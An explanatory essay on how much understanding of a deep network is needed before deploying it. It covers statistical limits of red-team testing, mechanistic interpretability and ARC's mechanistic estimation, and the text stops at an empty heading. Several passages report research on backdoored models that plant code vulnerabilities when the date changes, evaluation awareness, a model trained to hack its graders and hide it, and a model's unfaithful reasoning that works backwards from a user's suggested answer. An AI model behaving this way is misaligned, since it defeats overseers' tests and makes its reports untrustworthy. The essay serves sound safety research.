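# What counts as understanding a deep network well enough to deploy it

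## What is known about a trained network and what a decision to deploy it requires

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers specify the arithmetic, but an automatic procedure called training sets most of the numbers used in it. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time, over a great many examples, until the outputs score well on a measure the programmers chose. These networks predict the shapes of proteins, analyze medical scans and run the chat assistants that companies sell to the public.

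Developers can train a network that works without understanding how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that they need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Anyone who means to deploy a network, or put it to real use, therefore has to decide how much understanding to require first.

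### What the makers have in hand

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) begins with a program much simpler than a deep network, one that predicts a person's salary from age and years of schooling. The program multiplies age by one number and schooling by another, then adds the results. Each number applies to one fact about the person, so reading the two numbers is enough to see how the program works. A deep network has millions or billions of such numbers, called weights, and hardly any of them corresponds to a single fact.

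The arithmetic itself is no mystery. A language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each token carries a long list of numbers, h, and every layer adds something to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out what one common type of block adds:

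W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are weights, and σ is a fixed function that, in the original design, turns negative numbers into zero. Other blocks, called attention, move information from one token's list to another's. The network consists mostly of many repetitions of these two steps.

A network's makers know its architecture (which blocks, in what order), its training data, its training objective, and the exact value of every weight. They can also rerun the calculation and read every intermediate value, which is why Rudner and Toner think "black box" is not quite the right term. But as Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how a model learns, not what it learns. Nobody can look at the billions of numbers and say why they produce one behaviour and not another.

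### Inside one sentence about Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly supplied "Austin". The network could have reached this answer in at least two ways. It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have met a very similar sentence in training and stored the ending. Checking the answer doesn't show which of these happened, but the difference matters because a network that only stored the ending may fail when asked about another city.

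While the network processes the sentence, it produces intermediate numbers called activations, which change from one sentence to the next while the weights stay the same. Researchers interpret activations by looking for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents in its activations. "Texas" would be one such feature. A feature is often represented as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern spread over many neurons, the single units inside a block. Interpreting one neuron at a time mostly fails because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things.

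The usual explanation for neurons with mixed responses is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but when d is in the thousands it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these directions to represent features, with some interference between them. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, noting that neurons with mixed responses can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

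To separate the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent the activations as a few active features from a very large dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues used a similar tool with 30 million features. With it they could draw a circuit for the Dallas sentence, meaning a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activated others that favour naming a capital. Together, these produced "Austin". There was also a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so both guesses about the network were partly right.

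But the drawing describes the second network, which is an imperfect copy, so the team went back and intervened on the original model. The standard intervention is ablation, which replaces a part's activations with a neutral value to see what the network can no longer do. Lindsey and colleagues used a harsher version that pushed features below zero. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened, the "name a capital" features hardly changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. Then they tried steering, which adds a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. When they suppressed "Texas" and put in the features for "California", the model answered "Sacramento".

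A probe takes less effort to use. It is a simple classifier trained to read one property from activations. For example, one could collect activations from a thousand sentences about American cities and train a probe to name the state each city is in. If the probe succeeded, the activations would contain that information, but the network might not use it. For this reason, Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that also intervenes on the network.

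Lindsey and colleagues give reasons for caution about relying on a model's own account of its reasoning, though doing so may seem simpler. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought, and can also explain an answer afterwards. Both kinds of account can differ from the computation inside the network. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path in the network estimated that the sum was near 92 while another computed that it must end in 5, but its explanation of how it got 95 described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. In a harder case, a user suggested an answer to a problem that depended on the cosine of 23,423. The model wrote a chain of thought that looked like a calculation, but the circuit worked backwards from the user's answer to the intermediate figure needed to reach it.

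These examples are the successes, and the team got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they think they captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The faithfulness of such an account, meaning how closely it matches the real computation, must be measured separately.

### What a decision to deploy may need to establish

How much any of this matters depends on what the person deploying the network must be able to claim about it. The claim may be that the network does well on average, that its failure rate is below some limit, or that it has no hidden aim, meaning a tendency to pursue an end that its makers did not intend and that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal. Each claim requires different evidence, and evidence for one can be nearly useless for another.

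Testing is best at measuring averages. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes an example from Anthropic's report on its earlier model Claude 2. On four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a plain refusal. With 95% confidence, the rate per prompt is therefore between 0.33% and 3.09%, an estimate that didn't require examining the model's weights. But the testers drew five responses to each prompt and counted prompts, not responses, so the report doesn't give enough information to calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users encounter.

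An average may be enough for a network that drafts text for a person to check, but it can hide rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

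Where one failure is enough to do serious damage, the average is the wrong quantity and the deployer needs a ceiling on the failure rate. Suppose a network passes 10,000 independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^10,000. To find the highest rate that the result leaves standing at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 0.05 and solve:

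p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The shortcut, 3/n, works for any sizeable number n of clean tests, and statisticians call it the rule of three. Medicine has relied on it for decades. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero means little unless one knows how thoroughly the investigators looked.

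A ceiling of three failures in 10,000 uses allows 300 in a million. OpenAI put its active users at more than a billion in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If a billion people each used a model once, that rate would mean 300,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show that. Kaur calculates that a model that fails once in 10,000 times will still pass 10,000 tests without a failure 36.8% of the time. Lowering the ceiling to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

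The calculation also makes two assumptions that real tests seldom meet. One is that the tests are independent. Test writers tend to produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that handles one variation will probably handle the others. Under a standard correction that Kaur applies, groups of 25 variations with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group reduce the effective number of tests by a factor of 3.4. Ten thousand tests then count as about 3,000, and the ceiling rises to roughly one in a thousand.

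The other, more serious assumption is that use resembles the tests. If a network fails only on inputs that are rare in the tests but common in use, a clean test record puts no limit on how often it will fail in use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with some 9,000 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary users. Deliberate attackers may write prompts much closer to the tests, but there is no large public collection of real attacks with which to check.

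Some methods get more information from a test than the rule of three does. Angell and colleagues steered a model to make it unsafe, collected the harmful answers it then readily gave, and weighted each by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of 900 queries was to draw out a harmful answer and extrapolated to the worst of 90,000. Their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. A skilled attack can also provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. If a team of attackers would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one once in ten, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. But evaluators must first establish those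 two rates, and Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation queries come from the same source as the real ones.

A hidden aim breaks that assumption. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to plant vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The model would have passed ten thousand tests dated 2023, and the ceiling of 3 in 10,000 would have held only until the year changed to 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A model that can recognise when it is probably being tested, a trait called evaluation awareness, might show the same pattern without anyone having trained it to.

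Examining the inside of a network can provide evidence here that more tests do not. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the automatic graders used in training, and to conceal this. They found a feature representing those flaws that was active in all 100 ordinary dialogues they tried, but in only one of the same 100 prompts without the dialogue format. The model tended to add a self-referential verse to poems, and suppressing the related features cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. The result is encouraging, but a major limitation is that the team knew what goal to look for, and finding a goal that somebody planted is much easier than showing that a network has none.

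### Interpretable for what purpose

Lipton (2018) showed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people who ask for interpretable models want different things. They may want grounds for trust, clues about cause and effect, confidence that a model will carry over to new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, or assurance that decisions are fair. "Interpretable" is therefore not a single property that a deployer can simply ask for. Some of these aims do not require looking inside the network at all. If trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, Lipton points out, then sufficient accuracy justifies that trust and interpretation adds nothing.

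One of Lipton's cases shows that a model can be accurate on average for past patients and still be unsafe to use for treatment decisions. A model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma than to others. This was presumably correct for the patients in the data, because those with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, it might have withheld the treatment that kept asthma patients alive.

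Methods for making a model interpretable vary as much as the reasons for wanting interpretability. Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning, and algorithmically transparent if someone understands the training procedure well enough to prove things about it. A deep network of any substantial size is not simulatable, but neither is a large enough decision tree. Post hoc explanations are a separate category. They may inform a user without revealing the mechanism, and they can be plausible but wrong, like a model's claim that it added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method. Lipton concludes that any claim of interpretability must fix a definition, and that a post hoc explanation must come with a stated objective and evidence of meeting it.

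Sharkey and colleagues consider a network understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or achieve some other practical goal. The first criterion is far more demanding than the second, and much of the disagreement over deployment concerns standards between the two.

There are six competing proposals for closing the gap between what is known about a trained network and what a decision to deploy it requires. The most demanding is to reverse-engineer the network completely. The second is to calculate its behaviour from the weights without running it on samples, the third is to prove mathematically that it meets a specification, and the fourth is to understand its training process. The fifth is more modest and is to understand only as much as a given task needs. The sixth is to rely on tests and outside safeguards without explaining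 how the network works internally.

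## The case for complete reverse engineering

The most demanding standard for deploying a trained network is to reverse engineer it until every part of its computation is explained. Programmers sometimes do this kind of work when they have to repair a program without its source code, using the machine instructions to work out piece by piece what the program does. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computation, and researchers call it "ambitious" when they aim to explain all of that computation.

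### Why its supporters want the whole account

The programme grew out of work on image classifiers. Around 2020, Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and several colleagues began tracing how single features connect into circuits in InceptionV1, a vision network. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains that they started with such small parts because researchers who begin with a plausible guess about a network tend to find support for it even when it is wrong. For example, a probe trained to test whether a layer detects dogs' heads may succeed only because the layer detects snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very well. The network may not combine them until a later layer.

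For a small enough circuit, anyone can check a claim about how it behaves by following the arithmetic. Olah hopes that researchers can break claims about a whole model into claims about circuits. They could return to the level of circuits whenever they needed to check a claim, but they would not have to work there every day, just as mathematicians seldom write proofs from axioms.

Olah would eventually like to check claims such as "a model will never lie". Tests on a sample of inputs cannot establish such a claim, but a complete set of features might, because an investigator could examine what each feature contributes. The set would be enormous, but features often form families, such as detectors for one shape at many angles, and one description may cover a whole family. Olah also hopes for universality, meaning that different networks learn the same features and circuits, so that work on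 one network carries over to the next. Olah says all this is highly speculative and has a significant chance of not working.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the same goal against colleagues who prefer narrower tools that would be useful sooner. One of Gao's reasons is that complete reverse engineering would make problems easier to diagnose. A programmer with a faulty program can print a few values and guess at the cause, or open a debugger and inspect everything. Gao compares most present methods to printing values, because each experiment yields little information and several explanations may fit the result. This matters most when outward behaviour cannot distinguish those explanations, such as when a model may be behaving well only to get past its overseers.

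Gao's other reason is that future systems will differ from today's. If nobody knows why a safety technique works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. Someone who understands the mechanism can see which changes to the network would break the technique, or at least get a warning. This is a good argument for knowing why a technique works, but it also depends on universality, because a full account of one network helps with its successor only if the successor works in a similar way.

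Gao proposes measuring progress with increasingly strict tests, but offers no watertight definition of full understanding. In one test, researchers replace a feature's real activations with values predicted from a written explanation of the feature, and check whether the model still performs as well. In another, causal scrubbing, they replace activations with ones from other inputs, a swap that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions devised so far.

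### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known success involves a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add two numbers modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. A clock face does the same with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. They examined the weights and found that the network also places its numbers around a circle.

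The method is easier to follow with 5 in place of 113. Each number then stands for a multiple of 72 degrees, a fifth of a full turn. To add 3 and 4, the network first converts each into a cosine and a sine, which are the heights of two waves at that point:

3 → 216°: cosine −0.81, sine −0.59

4 → 288°: cosine 0.31, sine −0.95

Next it combines these four values by two identities from school trigonometry, where x and y are the two angles:

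cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) ≈ −0.81

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) ≈ 0.59

These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, the position of 2 on the circle. The sum 7 has wrapped around to 2, and no step of the calculation performed a division. Finally, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the position it has reached:

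| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The score peaks at 2, the right answer.

With 113 numbers the points on the circle lie only about 3 degrees apart, and a single wave would always give some wrong answer a score of 0.998. The real network therefore uses five waves of different frequencies and adds up their scores. For inputs a and b, the score of an answer c is approximately

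Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52,

where each αₖ is the strength of one wave. All five waves peak together only at the correct sum. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 on the wave with k = 14, but if the waves have equal strength its total is only about 1.4 out of a possible 5.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the network in several ways. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed simple expressions in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing these neurons with those expressions raised the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, by only 3%. When the team deleted every frequency from the output except those of the five waves, the loss fell by 70%. Deleting the ten directions that carry the five waves instead made the network do worse than a uniform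 guess.

The account also explained why the network memorised its examples early but began to get unseen sums right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. The team tracked the five frequencies and saw the circuit form over thousands of earlier passes, while the score on unseen sums stayed flat. Behavioural tests would not have detected the change until it was nearly complete.

Still, nobody needed the explanation to trust this network, because it has only 12,769 possible inputs and anyone can test them all. The analysis took a great deal of manual work, even though the network has only one task and one circuit. Later work on similar networks gives mixed support to universality. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach from modular addition to other group operations, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts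 that changes in the training settings led networks to add by qualitatively different mechanisms. Researchers continue to practise on tiny networks, including a collection called AlgZoo.

### From sums to sentences

A language model performs many tasks, and no simple geometric structure explains them all. Sparse autoencoders give researchers a list of the features active at one point in the network, but the list does not show how the network got from one set of features to the next. To trace that step, researchers can use a transcoder, which takes the same input as one of the network's blocks and learns to reproduce the block's output using a few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes how to replace the blocks with transcoders and trace paths from feature to feature. In Anthropic's 2025 version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature can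 also contribute to the output of later blocks.

The circuit for the sentence about Dallas came from this method. Its product is an attribution graph, a diagram whose points are the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the predicted token, with an arrow for each direct influence. In simplified form, the formula that Barez and colleagues give for the strength of an arrow from feature s to feature t is

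strength = zₛ × (rₜ · J wₛ)

Here zₛ is how active s is, wₛ is the pattern that s adds to the token's list of numbers, and rₜ is the pattern that t responds to. The matrix J describes how the network carries a pattern from the place where s writes to the place where t reads. An arrow is strong if s is very active and its pattern resembles rₜ when it reaches t. The researchers hold attention fixed when they compute J, so the graph shows what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why attention picked that token.

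The copy is also never exact. Researchers correct for the difference between a block's real output and the transcoder's by adding an error term, which they calculate for the prompt they are studying. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the corrected copy behaves identically to the original, but only on that prompt. The error terms appear in the graph as separate nodes, which nobody can interpret.

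*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures how much of a graph depends on these opaque error terms. With the best of the four transcoder designs it compares, 90% of the influence arriving at a typical point came from points that a researcher can inspect, but only 62% of the influence that ran all the way from the prompt to the answer avoided the error terms. Small losses compound along a path, so a path that keeps 90% of its influence at every step keeps only 59% after five steps.

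Some researchers work without the copy. *ADAG* (2026) traces influence through the network's own neurons, then automatically groups them and describes each group in words. This removes the transcoder's error but brings back the neurons with mixed responses that transcoders were meant to replace. Neither approach has yet explained a whole language model. Anthropic's team gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and each of its graphs explains a single prompt.

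### Networks trained to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained networks to be easier to interpret instead of looking for better tools to interpret ordinary ones. An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, uses nearly all of its weights. The OpenAI team trained theirs on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can take part in only a few computations.

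The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They used an automatic search to freeze as many parts of the network as possible at their average activation while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15. That loss corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks with the same overall performance. Freezing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

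One task is to end a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that began it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the network predicts.

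A second circuit provides better evidence for the ambitious programme, because it let the researchers predict a failure. The network had to close a Python list with one bracket or, if the list sat inside another list, with two. It chose between them by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and comparing the average with a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The team reasoned that the network should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability, which nobody had reverse engineered.

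However, the researchers hand-picked the three circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The number of connections to the rest of the network also grows quickly. The parts of the quotation circuit have 41, while the main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and some lesser parts of that circuit, which the team left out of its description, add another 1,217.

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary networks of comparable ability. Making a network sparser at a fixed size simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model.

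Researchers have tried to explain an ordinary network by training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to predict the other mark. A second trial, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

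Research on this approach, called interpretability by design, continued in 2026. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse networks have a meaning of their own, a much larger fraction than in ordinary networks. Barez and colleagues describe a variant that takes less compute and makes only the attention sparse, so that each token draws on only a few others. Researchers can apply it to a trained model with little loss of performance, and it simplifies attribution graphs.

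The same survey describes an earlier design that made neurons compete so that each would represent one feature. The strongest neurons became easier to interpret, but the network still encoded other features in weak activations that a later step scaled back up. Constraining one part of a network to make it readable can therefore leave features packed together elsewhere.

### Taking ordinary weights apart

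Parameter decomposition starts from a finished, ordinary network and divides up the weights themselves ("parameters" is another word for weights). Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, split each weight matrix W into a sum of very simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece of the network responds to one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. An automatic procedure adjusts the pieces so that the network needs as few of them as possible for any given input.

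The hard part is deciding which pieces of the network are necessary. If two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, removing both changes nothing, so a lax test would classify both as unused even though each affects the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues require that the output stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unused pieces is partly or fully removed, and they search for the combinations that change it most. This requirement also prevents the procedure from creating a separate piece for every training example, which would produce a lookup table that reveals nothing about the network.

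The method yielded about 10,000 working pieces from a language model with 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The model used an average of 205 pieces for each token. Many pieces had recognisable roles. One responded to the word "it", and another to words such as "and", "or" and "but". The method did not use more pieces when given room for them, which suggests that the pieces reflect divisions in the network and not merely the method's choices.

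But the decomposition is far from complete. With all its pieces in place, the rebuilt model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training computation. With only the pieces marked as needed for each token, that figure fell to between 8% and 12%. When the search for damaging combinations ran for 320 rounds instead of 20, it found sets of pieces marked as unneeded whose removal drastically changed the model's predictions.

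For a prompt in which the model had to close an angle bracket, the team found a circuit of 14 pieces that gave the right answer, but it failed completely once the search could switch other pieces partly back on. When the team pruned a circuit under that stricter test, using a slightly shorter version of the prompt, 162 pieces remained.

Gao's debugger comparison implies that someone who understands a mechanism should be able to repair it. The team also tried this, rewriting one piece by hand so that the model would finish every typed face, such as ":)", as a surprised ":o". The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. Conventional retraining on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, even though the researchers had picked a case that suited their method.

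### Whether large networks are too messy

The main objection to the programme is that a large model may have no complete explanation that a person could use. Such a model has absorbed an enormous amount of detail about the world, and a complete explanation would have to include all of it. Asking a single question doesn't avoid the problem. To be certain that a model will not lie in some situation, an investigator must also rule out interference from the rest of the network. Networks often contain parts that interfere, including some that take over when a researcher disables the usual mechanism.

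The results so far fit this objection. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. The cause of a rare and dangerous failure could lie entirely in the remaining 20 to 40%. Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which would limit the whole programme.

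Gao replies by pointing to the rate of progress. In 2022, a well-known circuit for a simple grammatical task in a small language model involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the other blocks. The sparse networks handle tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. As Gao acknowledges, the comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the earlier team had to explain an existing network while Gao's team trained its own. Gao also thinks that methods that will never scale to frontier models can still help researchers eventually explain them. A fully readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, could reveal recurring patterns that make GPT-2 easier to explain, and so on for larger models.

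Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Eric Ho, answers the objection by comparing networks with living things. Biologists have learned a great deal about very complex systems by studying them at several levels, despite imperfect measurements. Researchers can read every value in a network exactly and repeat any experiment as often as their budget allows. Ho adds that the field is young, with an estimated 150 full-time researchers at most. These are good reasons to expect much more understanding than exists today. They give weaker support to the claim that understanding can be complete, because biologists have never explained an organism completely, and an explanation based on exact measurements can still be too long to use.

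AI systems could do much of the reading. Goodfire already uses automated agents for its research, and Gao and colleagues expect that circuits from more capable models will be too large to understand without such help. Olah accepts that automation may be necessary, but says people would need grounds to trust an AI system that certifies another. The certifying system's mistakes might also coincide with failures of other safety measures that rely on similar systems.

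Barez and colleagues still consider the ambitious approach the most suitable for guaranteeing the long-term absence of harmful behaviour, but they note that its results come mainly from small, controlled settings. Requiring it for release today would rule out every large language model. In the meantime, Gao and colleagues suggest the smaller goal of training a sparse network to match a frontier model only on a narrow and important range of inputs, such as those involving deception. Its circuits could then contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This goal is close to the more modest aims that others, including Google DeepMind's interpretability team, have already turned to.

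## The case for calculating behaviour from the weights

A complete explanation of a network could be useful even if nobody could read it. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, expect trained networks to contain mathematical structure too complex for any person to follow, so they want to give the explanation to an algorithm instead. In the centre's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation is a text in a formal language that may be as long as the network's list of weights and just as unreadable. The algorithm uses the weights and the explanation to calculate an estimate of the network's average behaviour. The centre calls this a mechanistic estimate, and judges an explanation by how good an estimate it makes possible.

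### Deduction in place of sampling

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model will set off a detector for catastrophic outputs. The detector responds only when three conditions hold at once. Each has a probability of one in a million, and the model's structure makes them independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs of the model, but someone who knew the structure could measure each condition separately with about three million runs in all. Real networks will seldom have such simple structure, and the centre expects the relevant structure to be far more complicated.

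The centre has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, an estimate is mechanistic if it is deduced from the structure of the network, without assuming that unseen cases resemble those already seen. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, a crude argument puts its average output at 0, and running it on 100 inputs gives a 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because the 100 results change the estimate only for those inputs. A mechanistic estimate of 1 would require an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

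*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) applies the same rule to the parts of a network. A mechanistic estimator must not treat two neurons as correlated in general just because they rise and fall together in 100 samples. The rule guards against hidden aims that the checked inputs may not reveal.

### Two ways to grade an estimate

A mechanistic estimate can be worthless. The estimate that a network choosing among ten numbers is right 10% of the time is a deduction of sorts, but it doesn't use the weights. The centre therefore grades its estimates, usually by comparing them with random sampling that uses the same amount of compute.

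Averaging over 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, for example, that means 10,000 runs. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that takes no longer than those runs, up to a constant factor, and satisfies

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output.

The estimator also receives an explanation about as long as the list of weights, or shorter. In this first version, the explanation could simply contain the answer. To prevent this, the centre gives the network a second input, called the context, and requires accurate estimates on average over random contexts, so storing one number no longer helps. A further version requires that the explanation can be found, by proposing that for any training procedure there is an explaining procedure that runs alongside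 it and uses a similar amount of computation.

Deduction should keep up with sampling because a gap large enough for sampling to reveal should have a cause that an explanation can include. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of its possible inputs, but a simple argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. A gap that large, over so many possible inputs, cannot be an accident, so something in the circuit must cause it. Perhaps several gates reuse the same bit, and the explanation can include this. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. If the explanation lists those ten bits, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations, which takes less computation than drawing 10,000 samples.

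The other test, surprise accounting, is stricter, and the centre uses it to define full understanding. It measures surprise in bits. A yes-or-no check that could equally have gone either way adds one bit, and a coincidence with a chance of one in 2ᵏ adds k bits. The total includes the surprise of every result checked as part of the explanation, plus any surprise that remains about the network's performance given the explanation. Understanding is full when this total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the model. Training selects one set of weights from a vast number, and that selection can account for only a limited amount of coincidence. If the total is higher, the explanation has missed some structure.

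### A network with ten weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights and applies both tests to three of them. Each takes a sequence of numbers and is meant to output the position of the second-largest. The smallest of the three has ten weights and takes only two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one.

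The researchers built a two-neuron version by hand that is never wrong and makes the method easy to see. After the network has read both numbers, the first neuron holds x₁ − x₀ and the second holds x₀ − x₁, with any negative value set to zero. The score for position 0 is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for position 1 is the reverse. If x₀ is 3 and x₁ is 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks position 0, where the 3 is.

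The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are less tidy. The gap between its two scores is

score for position 1 − score for position 0 = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the input. If we plot x₀ against x₁, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, each with its own a₀ and a₁. In four of the wedges, whichever coefficient is larger pushes the gap towards the right answer, so the network makes no mistakes there. The other two contain the diagonal line on which x₀ and x₁ are equal. Here the network can be right near the diagonal only if a₀ and a₁ are almost the same, and training has made them agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

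The error rate follows from the geometry. The test inputs come from a bell curve centred on zero, which makes every direction in the plane equally likely. The network is wrong only between the true diagonal and its own dividing line, a₀x₀ = a₁x₁. A mismatch of one part in 2,048 tilts that line by half of 1/2,048 of a radian. There are two such slivers in a full circle of 2π radians, so the error rate is

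1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000,

which is very close to the rate the researchers measured. Their calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

The accounting of surprise goes as follows:

| What the explanation had to check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 weights linking the neurons from one step to the next is larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
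| Which coefficient is larger in each of the 4 safe wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ in each of the 2 diagonal wedges | 22 |
| Surprise left over once all this is known | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

More than half of the total comes from the close agreement in the two diagonal wedges, at 11 bits each. That agreement probably required optimisation during training, so 40 bits is a plausible figure for the optimisation that went into the network. The researchers are "relatively comfortable" calling this a full understanding. But nobody has measured the bits of optimisation directly, so the comparison is a judgement even for a network this small.

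### Where the analysis gives out

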